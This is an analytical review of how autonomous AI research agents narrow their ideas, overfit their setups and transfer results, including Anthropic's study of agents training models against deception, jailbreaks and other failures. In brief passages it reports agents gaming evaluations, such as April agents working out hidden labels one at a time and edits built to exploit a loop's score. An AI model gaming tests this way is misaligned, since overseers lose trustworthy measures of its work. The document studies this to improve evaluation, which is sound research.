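Research agents that run for long enough tend to settle on a few kinds of idea. This could make results that only hold in one setup more likely, because trying hundreds of small variations on one idea gives an agent many chances to fit the details of its setup. The evidence for this is mixed. In one set of experiments, agents narrowed their search and most of their gains failed to appear on other tasks, but making them vary their ideas recovered much of the loss. In another, nearly all the agents used one well-known technique, and their methods still worked in other setups.

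### Counting kinds of idea

Researchers usually measure this narrowing with Shannon entropy. They sort an agent's methods into families, such as data filtering or combining several models, and compute

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of methods in family $i$. If eight methods all belong to one family, the entropy is 0 bits. Four methods in each of two families give 1 bit, two in each of four give 2 bits, and one in each of eight gives 3 bits. Uneven shares count for less: ten methods in one family and one in another give only 0.44 bits. Raising 2 to the power $H$ turns the entropy into an equivalent number of equally used families, so 1.9 bits is like having 3.7 families in play.

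The entropy depends on how approaches are grouped into families. If "change the training data" is a single family, an agent's move from filtering examples to writing new ones doesn't register as a change. Entropy also doesn't measure quality, so a drop may only mean that the agent has found the best approach.

### Different starting points

In the April study, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into eleven families, then used entropy to measure how widely the agents were spread across those families over time. The team without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with assigned directions stayed spread out, improved faster and finished well ahead. There was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference.

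In development runs, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but the agents did much worse with these than with vague directions. The pool was weighted heavily toward self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed when the agents tried them.

The agents in the August study converged even more. For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which every agent could read in a shared survey. However, on two of the ten problems, the agents switched to a different training method about halfway through, once it scored better.

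Chen and colleagues then used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests, to test whether different starting points would help. Some teams of five agents received no human idea, some shared one, and some received five different ones. The researchers ran each kind of team seven times and measured entropy over windows of eleven methods. Five different ideas raised the early entropy to 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for one shared idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, meaning about ten of every eleven methods came from one family. The teams' scores were too close to separate, though those without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

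The two studies can both be right, because they compared different things. One of the April teams kept working on different ideas and the other did not, whereas all the August teams soon worked on the same idea. The August result shows that early variety may not last, but it can't show how much variety would help if it lasted.

The August agents also had more reason to converge. Published work already offered strong methods against jailbreaks, while the earlier methods for weak-to-strong supervision had done poorly. Each August agent with a human idea received a complete proposal but was allowed to drop it if another method clearly did better, and a leaderboard showed which methods were winning. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), an analysis of 10,000 experiments, describes a similar case in which two agents with a shared leaderboard began with different choices and drifted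 toward the same pretrained model. Entropy fell from about 2.8 to 0.8, then rose to 3.8 when "diversity budgets" made the agents explore again, so narrowing can be reversed.

Sharing results may also help. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from a sycophancy run, the agents closed 17.1% of the headroom instead of 23.3%. This compares only one run of each kind, and repeated runs differed by more than this 6.2-point gap.

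More variety does not reliably produce more general methods. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues let agents train only methods that an AI judge scored above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The winning methods matched or beat those from ordinary runs on the benchmarks that guided the search. In separate simulated conversations, the unusual method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the unusual method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one despite its higher benchmark score, and barely better than no training. An established technique has at least worked for other people on other models, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on one setup.

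Most other evidence is about scores rather than whether methods transfer. Zou and colleagues found that among agents using the same language model, those that explored more varied ideas tended to score higher. But across the ten August problems, scores kept rising while diversity stayed flat or fell slightly.

### Complexity as a warning sign

An agent that stays with one idea can still add to it. Wen and colleagues worried that their agents would combine twenty tricks into a method that fit one dataset and was hard to reproduce elsewhere. They tracked complexity using Claude's ratings, lines of code and lines of pseudocode. Complexity rose with PGR at first, then stayed nearly level while PGR kept rising.

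In August, the methods grew more complex throughout the search on all ten problems. An AI grader rated the complexity of each method from its written description, on a scale from 1 (a single standard training step) to 100 (six or more interacting parts across several stages). The August agents could copy and extend each other's code, which makes it easy for parts to accumulate. Their runs were also shorter, at most 240 agent-hours compared with about 800 in April, so they may have ended before complexity leveled off.

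More complex methods had higher scores, but mostly because they came later. Suppose early methods have an average complexity of 30 and close 10% of the headroom, while late ones have a complexity of 60 and close 20%. Pooling the two groups produces a strong correlation between complexity and score, even if the more complex late methods do no better than the simpler late ones. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the correlation shrank toward zero and sometimes reversed, so the extra parts probably didn't raise the scores.

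Complexity is a useful warning sign only if complex methods transfer worse than simple ones, and neither study tested this. Evidence from other cases is mixed. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, an overlong formula replaced a good one, which is consistent with complexity being a warning sign. But choosing the most common answer to a math problem is a very simple method, and it exploited a pattern in the data. There is good reason to remove a complicated method's parts one at a time to see which ones matter, but simple methods also need a transfer test.

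### How early choices shape the result

Identical agents can settle on different approaches even when they work on the same data. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of an agent on one programming task, all from the same empty start. The copies' best scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the gaps remained after much more computing. The researchers had a language model judge which submissions took similar approaches, then used its answers to map the submissions. Each run stayed mostly in one of five regions of the map, which they call idea basins.

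The agent's chat history seems to help keep it on one approach. Cai and colleagues periodically started four copies from the agent's current files with an empty chat history, let them work, and continued from the best one. On a shape-packing puzzle, three of the copies stayed with the old approach, but the fourth switched to a new one in its first submission. That run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for ordinary runs. Across eleven tasks, with scores scaled to between 0 and 1, clearing the history alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, running parallel copies alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

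The result depends on what the agent happened to try first, which is called path dependence. Differences in the data can't explain why the results differed, because all eight runs had the same task. So when agents find different methods on different datasets, one method might still work for all of them.

Wijaya (2026) bases this conclusion on 3,106 experiments, reported in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*. Wijaya adapted Karpathy's loop to train small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, for five minutes each. The models learned to predict English text, protein sequences, or drug-like molecules written as strings of characters. In 13 runs of about 100 experiments each, an agent could change both the network's design and its training settings. For comparison, in other runs an agent could change only the training settings, or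 designs were chosen at random.

The best designs clustered by type of data. On average, two designs for different types differed 1.43 times as much as two designs for the same type, and randomly shuffling the labels rarely produced a ratio that large ($p=0.004$). But when Wijaya trained each design on the other types of data, it worked about as well as the designs found for those types. He classified all 41 of the agent's innovations as universal, meaning that they lost less than 1% when transferred, though he had predicted that only 35% would be. He thinks early results on each type of data steered the agent toward different changes, all of which happened to work everywhere.

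The 1% tolerance is too loose to settle this, because the whole search improved scores by so little. The table shows how much worse each design scored than the design found on that data. A negative number means the design scored better. The last row, calculated from the average scores, gives the same comparison for the agent's starting design.

| Design | On molecules | On proteins | On text |
|---|---|---|---|
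| Found on molecules | – | −0.08% | −0.02% |
| Found on proteins | −0.71% | – | +0.80% |
| Found on text | +0.05% | −0.15% | – |
| Starting design, before any search | +1.7% | +0.2% | +2.7% |

On proteins, the starting design would pass as universal even though it contains none of the agent's innovations. A design could lose more than half of the search's gain on molecules, or more than a third on text, and still be within the tolerance. The protein design lost 0.80% on text, about 30% of the search's gain there. The $p$-value of $2\times10^{-19}$ for the 41 innovations doesn't solve this problem, because the test only rejects the guess of 35% and relies on the same tolerance.

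Some results support Wijaya's reading. When tested on text, the design found on molecules matched the design found on text, so it apparently kept all of the 2.7% improvement the search had gained there. On molecules, the agent that could change only the training settings reached 0.581 bits per byte, better than the 0.586 of the agent that could also change the design. The distinctive molecule designs therefore probably did not meet a special need of molecules. Several of the innovations, such as gated layers and attention heads that share stored information, were already standard in language models.

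Path dependence is a plausible explanation for the molecule and text results, but the protein results are almost no evidence either way. A better test would measure how much of the search's gain each innovation keeps, and start several runs on the same data with different first edits. If the first edit mattered more than the data, the final designs would cluster by first edit.

### Gains that stay inside the loop

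*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that narrowing and poor transfer go together. The researchers ran loops like Karpathy's on four tasks: training a small language model, teaching a model to follow instructions, improving a model's mathematical reasoning, and improving the program that prompts a model. They also measured progress on audit tasks that the agent never saw. These tasks called for similar abilities but came from other datasets. The mathematics loop used grade-school problems, and its audit tasks were science questions and harder mathematics.

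The agents' edits increasingly did the same kind of thing. A simple comparison of the edits did not show this narrowing because the agents continued to edit different lines of code. On instruction following, entropy over nine kinds of edit fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats between iterations 30 and 300, the equivalent of going from 5.8 equally used kinds to 3.3. By iteration 200 of the language-model task, 74% of the accepted edits adjusted the optimizer or its learning-rate schedule, often by small amounts, such as changing the number of warm-up steps from 200 to 220.

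He et al. call this algorithmic mode collapse and explain it in three steps. Language models propose familiar kinds of edits more often, the loop accepts small and predictable edits more often, and the agent then imitates the edits in its history. Suppose 60% of proposals are small adjustments and 40% are structural changes, and the loop accepts 20% of the small adjustments and 10% of the structural changes. Small adjustments then make up 75% of accepted edits. If the next proposals copy that mix, small adjustments rise to 86% of accepted edits, whether or not they offer the largest improvements.

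Only 38% to 49% of the gain inside the loop appeared on the audit tasks. The table compares the ordinary agent with a search that drew edits at random from a fixed list the model wrote at the start, and with an agent using the researchers' remedy. Each cell gives the gain inside the loop, then the gain on the audit tasks, calculated from the reported ratios.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Random edits | Agent with the remedy |
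|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model training (nats per token) | 0.142 / 0.058 | 0.073 / 0.057 | 0.139 / 0.108 |
| Instruction following (points) | 8.9 / 4.1 | 4.1 / 3.3 | 8.8 / 7.0 |
| Mathematical reasoning (points) | 11.7 / 4.4 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 11.5 / 8.5 |
| Prompting (points) | 9.4 / 4.6 | 5.0 / 4.0 | 9.3 / 7.6 |

Random edits gained only about half as much as the ordinary agent inside the loop, but 81% to 98% as much on the audit tasks. So nearly everything the agent gained by learning from its scores did not carry over to the audit tasks.

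The audit tasks can detect real improvements. When He et al. applied 12 edits from published training recipes, an average of 93% of the gain carried over to the audit tasks. For eight edits they designed to exploit the loop's score, an average of 11% carried over.

Their remedy favors kinds of edit that the agent has recently neglected and rejects edits whose descriptions closely resemble recent ones. Every ten iterations, it also checks the audit tasks and returns to an earlier version if the gap between inside and outside gains has grown too wide. Because this check uses the audit tasks, the researchers scored the finished pipelines on separate blind tasks that no part of the loop had used.

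The first two parts increase variety without using any outside score. Together they raised the share of the gain that appeared on the blind tasks from 0.41 to 0.67, with almost no loss inside the loop. Since they changed only which edits the agent tried, this is good evidence that narrowing caused some of the poor transfer. The audit check alone raised the share to 0.62 but left most of the narrowing in place, and all three parts together raised it to 0.74. Making the language model's output more random had little effect on the narrowing or the transfer.

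The three-step explanation is less certain. If it were right, favoring neglected kinds of edit should counter the narrowing more than rejecting near-duplicates does, because only favoring neglected kinds changes the mix of proposals. But rejecting near-duplicates countered it more. The number of distinct clusters of ideas fell by 68% in ordinary runs, by 46% when the loop favored neglected kinds, and by 39% when it rejected near-duplicates.

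The experiment also doesn't show whether the gains from the tiny adjustments were accumulated luck or real improvements that work only for one dataset and a five-minute run. Either kind of gain would disappear on the audit and blind tasks, which all use other datasets.

Narrowing does not always have this effect. The August agents concentrated on single techniques, yet their methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. One difference is that each of their methods had to improve several benchmark scores at once, while each of He and colleagues' loops had to improve only one.

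## How scoring on several domains changes the search

An agent that sees scores from a single domain will keep any method that raises them, even one that exploits a quirk of that domain. If it has to improve its scores in several domains at once, exploiting a quirk helps only if all of them share it. This is presumably why Anthropic suggested letting agents test on several domains while they search. The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how different the domains are and how the experimenters combine the scores.

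### How many quirks get through

Suppose an agent has found 150 methods that work on chat preferences, and each exploits a quirk of the chat data. Each has a 0.3 chance of also working in any other domain, independently of how it did elsewhere. The expected number that still work after $k$ more domains is

$$150\times 0.3^{k}.$$

On average, 45 of these methods would pass one more domain, 13.5 would pass two, 4 would pass three and 1.2 would pass four. A single remaining method can still win the search, and there is a 70% chance that at least one passes all four. With seven more domains instead of four, that chance falls to about 3%.

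General methods mostly pass the same tests. If the agent has also found ten methods with a 0.9 chance of working in each new domain, they are initially one in sixteen of its candidates. After four more domains, about 6.6 of them remain alongside the 1.2 quirks, so roughly five in six of the surviving methods are general. A longer search that finds ten times as many quirks needs only two more domains to offset the increase. Running the 150 quirks on four more domains takes 600 tests, but only about 213 if the agent drops each method at its first failure.

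Testing on several domains has more effect during a search than on a finished list of methods, because the agent builds later methods on the ones it keeps. If the agent's tenth method works on only one domain and is rejected, the agent won't spend the next hundred attempts refining it. The agent can also learn from which domains a method fails on. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, the evaluator returned a score for each benchmark as well as the combined one, so an agent could see where a method had failed and try to repair it.

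However, the calculation assumes that each method relies on one quirk. An agent could combine three tricks, one that works only on chat, one only on mathematics and one only on code. The combination would improve all three scores and probably do nothing in a fourth domain. Scoring on more domains makes this harder to do, but only a test on a domain the agent has never seen can detect it.

### When the domains are related

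The assumption of independence is also optimistic. Suppose the same people built all four extra domains in the same way, so that a quirk that works in one has a 0.9 chance of working in the next. The first domain still removes 105 of the 150 methods, but the other three together remove only 12 more. That leaves 33 survivors, compared with one if the domains were independent.

Even unrelated domains filter less well than the simple calculation suggests, because some quirks are more common than others. Suppose 50 of the methods exploit something found in 80% of domains, and the other 100 exploit something found in 5%. The average chance is still 0.3, and 45 methods still survive the first new domain. But nearly all of these rely on the common quirk, and about 20 are left after four domains. In general, if $q$ is the share of domains in which a method works, the expected number of survivors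 among $N$ methods is

$$N\,\mathbb{E}[q^k]\;\ge\; N\,(\mathbb{E}[q])^k,$$

so using the average chance always gives the most optimistic answer.

The harder problems in the April study filtered out so little because they shared the easier problems' patterns.

Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing benchmarks with different sources and framings. Their three jailbreak benchmarks disguise harmful requests by adding a string of text that confuses the model, asking it to play a role, or rewording the request. A method that only taught the model to recognize odd strings would fail on the other two. The three privacy benchmarks come from separate publications, but the three deception benchmarks are all parts of one collection, MASK, so a quirk of its construction could easily appear in all three.

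Using one scorer for several domains can also link their scores. When Chen and colleagues moved to larger models, they rated each one on ten kinds of unsafe behavior. Separate benchmarks for each behavior would have taken 30 to 50 evaluations per model, so they had an AI judge rate all ten from the same 548 simulated conversations. This was much faster, but a method that exploited a bias in that judge could raise all ten scores together.

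### Discovery datasets and hidden test datasets

Domains that guide the search can't also test its result, so DiscoGen, a task generator from Goldie and colleagues, divides the datasets in each task into two groups. The agent can experiment freely on the discovery datasets, and DiscoGen then evaluates the finished algorithm on hidden test datasets. Goldie and colleagues call the two groups "meta-train" and "meta-test" because the agent is developing a way of training models.

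In DiscoGen's example task, the agent writes the loss function and the network for a reinforcement learning algorithm. Both start out empty. The optimizer, the training loop and the rest of the code are fixed, and the system overwrites any changes to them before the final test. The discovery datasets are Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, and Freeway, a simple road-crossing game. The hidden datasets are Pusher, in which a robot arm moves an object, and Craftax, a survival game. DiscoGen creates the code for the hidden datasets only after the search has ended, so the agent can't find it during the search.

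One of the two hidden datasets, Pusher, is a simulated robot like Ant, so a method that exploits something about robot simulation could carry over. The other, Craftax, is much less like either discovery dataset, so success on it would be better evidence of a general method.

DiscoGen can also divide the same datasets in many other ways. Each one can be a discovery dataset, a hidden one or unused, and every task needs at least one of the first two kinds. With $d$ datasets, this allows

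$$3^d-2^{d+1}+1$$

divisions, or about 1.58 million for the 13 datasets of this type. Researchers could therefore vary the number of discovery datasets while keeping the hidden ones fixed, which is the comparison needed to measure how much each additional domain helps.

When a team has few domains, using more of them in the search makes it more likely to produce a good method but leaves fewer hidden domains to reveal a bad one. Suppose a team has six domains and the agent finds 150 quirks in the first. If the search uses five domains and one stays hidden, about 1.2 quirks survive the search, but any that wins has a 30% chance of passing the final test. If the search uses three and the other three stay hidden, 13.5 quirks survive, but a winning quirk has less than a 3% chance of passing all three final tests. A team that can repeat the search might prefer to hide only one domain, as long as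 it finds a new hidden domain each time.

### Combining the scores

The agent usually climbs one number, so someone has to decide how to combine the domains. Raw scores are hard to combine because a model that starts at 90% has less room to improve than one that starts at 50%. Chen and colleagues first convert each score into headroom closed,

$$c_i=\frac{\text{score}_i-\text{baseline}_i}{\text{optimum}_i-\text{baseline}_i},$$

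where the baseline is the untrained model's score in domain $i$ and the optimum is 1. On one of their hallucination benchmarks the baseline was 0.577, so a method that reached 0.789 would have closed half the headroom. A method that made the model worse would have a negative $c_i$.

There are several ways to combine $k$ such numbers:

$$\text{arithmetic mean}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k c_i,\qquad \text{geometric mean}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^k c_i\Big)^{1/k},\qquad \text{worst case}=\min_i c_i .$$

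The geometric mean counts as zero if any $c_i$ is zero or negative. In the runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues instead used a coverage-weighted geometric mean,

$$\frac{|\mathcal I|}{k}\Big(\prod_{i\in\mathcal I}c_i\Big)^{1/|\mathcal I|},$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the set of domains in which the method helped at all. It takes the geometric mean over those domains only, then multiplies by the share of all domains that they make up. The table applies each formula to methods tested in three domains.

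| Headroom closed | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Worst case | Coverage-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.6, 0.6, −0.1 | 0.37 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.40 |

The first method looks like a quirk and the second like a general improvement, but the arithmetic mean rates them equally. If the first method closed 0.91 of the headroom in its one domain, an agent optimizing the arithmetic mean would prefer it. Averaging over three domains divides the value of a one-domain quirk by three but doesn't remove it from the search. Testing on several domains therefore filters out quirks only if the score falls sharply when any domain fails, as the geometric mean and the worst-case score do.

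An average can also hide complete failure in some domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error of 0.25 could mean no errors in three-quarters of domains and only errors in the rest. They study a learner that picks the model with the lowest worst-case error over the domains it has seen. A worst-case score, however, gives a research agent no credit for progress outside the worst domain.

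With the geometric mean, progress in any domain raises the score, but the hardest domain has the most influence. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.02 of the headroom in three domains scores 0.23. Closing the rest of the headroom in the first domain would raise the score only to 0.25, whereas going from 0.02 to 0.04 in the third would raise it to 0.29. Chen and colleagues told their agents in the briefing that the lowest benchmark would limit the total. In one of their runs on sycophancy, the best method closed 41% of the headroom on one benchmark and 1.5% on another, and its overall score was only 6%. The arithmetic mean would have been at least 14%.

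This gives an agent a strong reason to work on its weakest domain, but it also makes the score sensitive to luck there. With about 200 test examples and a baseline of 0.577, the standard error is about 8% of the headroom. A method that truly closes 2% of the headroom could easily appear to close 10% or to make the model slightly worse. In the example with 0.8 in the other two domains, the combined score would then be 0.40 or zero. An agent that picks the best of 150 such scores will tend to pick methods that scored well by luck on the hardest benchmark, so that benchmark should probably have the largest test set.

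Chen and colleagues introduced the coverage-weighted version because the plain geometric mean over ten kinds of behavior would fall to zero if even one stayed at its baseline. They expected this to happen easily because they thought most behaviors were already close to the safest possible score. But in their own results, the two untrained models averaged 6.2 and 6.5 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 10, which doesn't really fit that explanation. Still, a method that closes 30% of the headroom in nine domains and none in the tenth seems to deserve more than zero, and the coverage-weighted score gives it 0.27.

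However, this score filters out much less. As the table shows, it rates the one-domain quirk as highly as the general improvement, and it gives its highest rating to the method that does harm in the third domain. Chen and colleagues dealt with harm separately by rejecting any method that made one of the ten behaviors significantly worse.

The formula can also give an agent a higher score for leaving a domain alone than for improving it a little. If the method with nine gains of 30% goes from closing none of the headroom in the tenth domain to closing 1%, its score falls from 0.27 to 0.21, because the small gain now enters the geometric mean. The tenth gain would have to exceed 10% to raise the score. A simple alternative would be to use the plain geometric mean but replace any $c_i$ below a small value, such as 0.01, with that value. The method would then score 0.21 whether it closed 1% in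 the tenth domain or nothing, and any further gain would raise its score.

### Four domains as a statistical sample

A method that does well in four domains may still fail in most others. To see how much four results can guarantee, suppose that someone draws $n$ domains at random from all the domains of interest, and that a method's score in each lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average over the sample, $\bar c$, is likely to be from the average over all domains, $\mu$:

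$$\Pr\big(|\bar c-\mu|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

If we set the right-hand side to 0.05, then $t=\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$, which is 0.68 for four domains. If one fixed method averages 0.8 on those four domains, we can say with 95% confidence only that its true average is above 0.12.

The guarantee weakens further because an agent compares many methods. The bound in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* can be applied to a list of 150 methods, with $n$ counting domains instead of validation examples. At the same 95% confidence, the margin for four domains is over 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes 435 domains, compared with 185 for a single method. These figures also assume that the list is fixed in advance, which isn't true of a real search.

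Collecting more examples within each domain doesn't help show whether a method will work in other domains. A team with 50,000 examples from each of four domains can measure very accurately how a method does in those four, but it still has only four domains from which to judge how the method will do elsewhere.

Passing every test is stronger evidence than Hoeffding's inequality implies. Suppose a method either works in a domain or doesn't. If it works in a share $p$ of all domains, it has a $p^4$ chance of passing four random tests, which is under 5% when $p$ is below 0.47. So if one method is chosen in advance and passes all four, it probably works in about half of all domains or more. If the method is instead picked from 150 candidates because it passed all four, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of only 14%. To raise that bound to 90%, the method would have to pass 76 tests in a row,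 which is far fewer than the 435 required by Hoeffding's inequality but far more than any agent in these studies had available.

Researchers also don't draw domains at random. Goldie and colleagues chose the datasets for their fixed set of tasks roughly at random, but reserved the slow ones for the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, which excludes behaviors that a model almost always or almost never gets right. These choices are sensible and practical, but even hundreds of domains chosen this way would not strictly justify the guarantee.

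### What more domains and more varied domains add

Baxter studied a similar problem mathematically in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011, first published in 2000), long before research agents existed. In the paper, a learner faces a stream of related tasks and uses some of them to choose a restricted set of possible solutions, called a bias, that should make later tasks easier. For example, a step that straightens images of handwritten characters helps with every letter. An agent looking for a training method has much the same job, since a good method should also help with tasks the agent has not seen. Baxter warned that a bias learned from a single task is "likely to be specific to that task", which is close to what Anthropic wrote about its agents.

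Baxter proved that a bias that works on enough randomly drawn tasks will probably work on new ones from the same source. The number of tasks required is at least

$$\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $C$ measures how many really different biases the learner could choose. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 130,000 tasks even if $C$ is 1. The constants are very loose, so the result is more useful for showing how the requirement grows. It rises only with the logarithm of the number of choices, as in the filtering example. The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ improves to $1/\varepsilon$ if the learner makes no errors on the tasks it has seen, which is also why a perfect record is so much more informative.

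A good average can still include bad failures. Baxter notes that if the average error over new tasks is at most 0.1, up to one task in five could have an error of 0.5 or more.

Using more domains does reduce the data needed from each. When the learner is choosing features for a neural network, Baxter's bound on the examples per task has the form $a+b/n$, where $n$ is the number of tasks. The first term is what each task would need even if the learner already had the right features, and the second is divided among the tasks. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives a requirement of the same form for a single model that has to work across domains. If $a$ were 500 and $b$ were 4,000, four domains would need 1,500 examples each and forty would need 600, but the requirement would never fall below 500. Zheng's formula omits a positive term from the derivation,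 so it understates the bound's requirement, by at most a factor of two.

The variety of domains also matters. Zheng's bound on errors in new domains includes the average distance between the training domains and the new ones, and adding more domains of the same kind doesn't reduce that distance. Zheng cites earlier work with Teng that found a few training domains can be enough if they differ strongly from one another.

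Dwork and colleagues come closest to explaining when a few domains are enough. They assume only that at least one model does reasonably well in every domain, and ask how many random domains a learner must see to find a model that does well in nearly all of them. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number is proportional to what they call the domain shattering dimension, the size of the largest set of domains that can be shattered. A set is shattered if, for every subset, some available model does well in exactly the domains in that subset and clearly badly in the others.

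For a research agent, the corresponding question is which combinations of success and failure its methods can produce. With chat, mathematics and code, there are eight combinations. If the agent can find a method for each of them, we can't infer from a method's success on chat and mathematics whether it works on code. But if every method that works on chat and mathematics also works on code, the set is not shattered, and adding a test on code would not rule out any more methods.

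Dwork and colleagues also prove that the dimension is 1 when all the domains are similar in a suitable sense. This is consistent with the finding that related domains make a weak filter, because whether related domains are enough depends on where people will use the method. If every future domain resembles the ones in the search, a few are enough, because a method that relies on a quirk they all share will keep working. The filter fails when the domains in the search resemble each other but future domains differ from them.

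A handful of domains can therefore be enough in practice, although no worst-case guarantee covers so few. Many quirks are accidents of how someone collected or labeled a dataset, and a second team working from other sources is unlikely to repeat the same accident. If the chance of a repeat is 0.05, testing on two such datasets reduces 150 quirks to an expected 0.4. In this idealized calculation, one such dataset removes as many quirks as 28 datasets that each leave 90% of them in place. When the budget allows only one more domain, the best choice is probably data that other people produced by a different process, even if its subject is the same.

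## Experiments with one benchmark and with many

Most of the direct evidence on using several benchmarks to score agents comes from Anthropic's August 2026 study. Agents that had to improve three to five benchmarks at once found methods that also worked on a hidden benchmark, while agents that saw scores from only one often found methods that failed on others. This supports Anthropic's advice to test on several domains, but the comparison has gaps, and other groups' experiments give mixed results.

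### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on one alignment failure (an unwanted behavior such as deception or sycophancy) at a time. For each failure, they chose an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper about it before seeing any results, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Separate software then scored the trained model.

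The agents knew which benchmarks they would be judged on and how the untrained model scored on each, but they never saw the test questions. They also had to submit a trained model rather than a list of predictions, so they could not work out hidden labels one at a time, as some of the April agents did. An AI monitor read each method's code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or answers from a larger model.

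Each failure also had a hidden benchmark, which had to test the same mechanism with different material. For example, the scored deception benchmarks measured whether a model lies under pressure, so the hidden one did too. A test of whether the model lies when told to would not have qualified, because the researchers consider that a separate mechanism. A good result on the hidden benchmark therefore means that a method works in new situations, but not that it prevents every kind of deception.

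The table gives the number of separate publications behind each set of scored benchmarks, because several benchmarks belong to one collection. The last column shows the larger model the researchers later used to repeat the training, and its size relative to the original model.

| Failure | Headroom closed on scored benchmarks | Separate sources | Hidden benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
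| Reward hacking | 96% | 2 | MACHIAVELLI | Qwen, 2× |
| Deception | 82% | 1 | DeceptionBench | Gemma, 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2 | InjecAgent | Qwen, 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 2 | StrongREJECT | Olmo instead of Phi, 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 | Two-person scenes with new occupations | Phi instead of Olmo, 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3 | Another part of PrivaCI-Bench, which was also scored | Phi, 3.7× |
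| Power seeking | 41% | 2 | New games from MACHIAVELLI, which was also scored | Phi instead of Llama, 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | 2 | SummEdits | Llama, 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 3 | SciQ | Phi instead of Olmo, 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 2 | SYCON-Bench | Qwen, 2× |

### Results on new data and larger models

The method at the top of each leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. If the methods had no effect there, each would be about as likely to lower a score as to raise it, and ten improvements out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries. So the methods clearly improved scores beyond the benchmarks that guided the search. Comparison with an untrained model is a weak test, though, because an improvement of any size counts, and ordinary safety training might have passed it too.

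For each failure, the researchers then applied the leading method, chosen by hidden score, to a larger model. The gains held up on all ten larger models. Four of these came from a different model family, which is a harder test than a change of size alone. For instance, the power-seeking method was found on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and also worked on a 14-billion-parameter Phi model.

One likely reason is that most of the agents' methods (about 74%) create new training data from the answers of whichever model they are training. For example, a method that records a model's answers in a neutral setting, then trains the model to give the same answers under pressure, can be applied to any model that knows the answers.

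Choosing a method by its hidden score slightly inflates that score, because the choice favors methods that scored well by luck. With three equally good methods and a 200-question benchmark, the average inflation is at most about 3 percentage points. The tests on larger models used the same hidden benchmarks, so some of this inflation could carry over to them, but it can't affect the audits.

In an audit, an AI auditor invents a new scenario and talks to the model for one, three or five turns, and a judge rates the model's worst behavior from 1 (safest) to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods were safer than the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation, but the size of the improvement varied a lot. In three-turn audits, the prompt-injection method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to the safest possible score and similar to the 79%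 of the headroom it closed on the benchmarks. The deception method lowered the rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, compared with 82% on the benchmarks.

The design of the deception method may help explain the shortfall. The agent had the model answer questions in neutral conditions, then trained it to give the same answers when the prompt offered a bribe or contained a false claim. It also used pairs of passages that differed only in whether one statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements rather than contradict everything. The training data included separate examples for questions, passages to continue and false premises. The three scored MASK benchmarks test honesty in similar formats, so the agent may have combined separate fixes for the formats it knew it would face.

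The method still worked on DeceptionBench, which comes from another source, so it can't be only a set of narrow fixes. An experienced human researcher also proposed the same central idea for this model without seeing the agent's work. That researcher knew which benchmarks would count, so the agreement is only modest evidence that the idea is general.

### Searches with a single benchmark

To test whether the variety of benchmarks caused these results, Chen and colleagues repeated some searches with only one scored benchmark. They started with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model processes. A team of agents saw scores only from Open-Prompt-Injection, and the researchers then tested the team's winning method on the other benchmarks.

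| Benchmark | Role in this search | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | Scored | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | Unseen | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | Unseen | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | Unseen | 69.4% |

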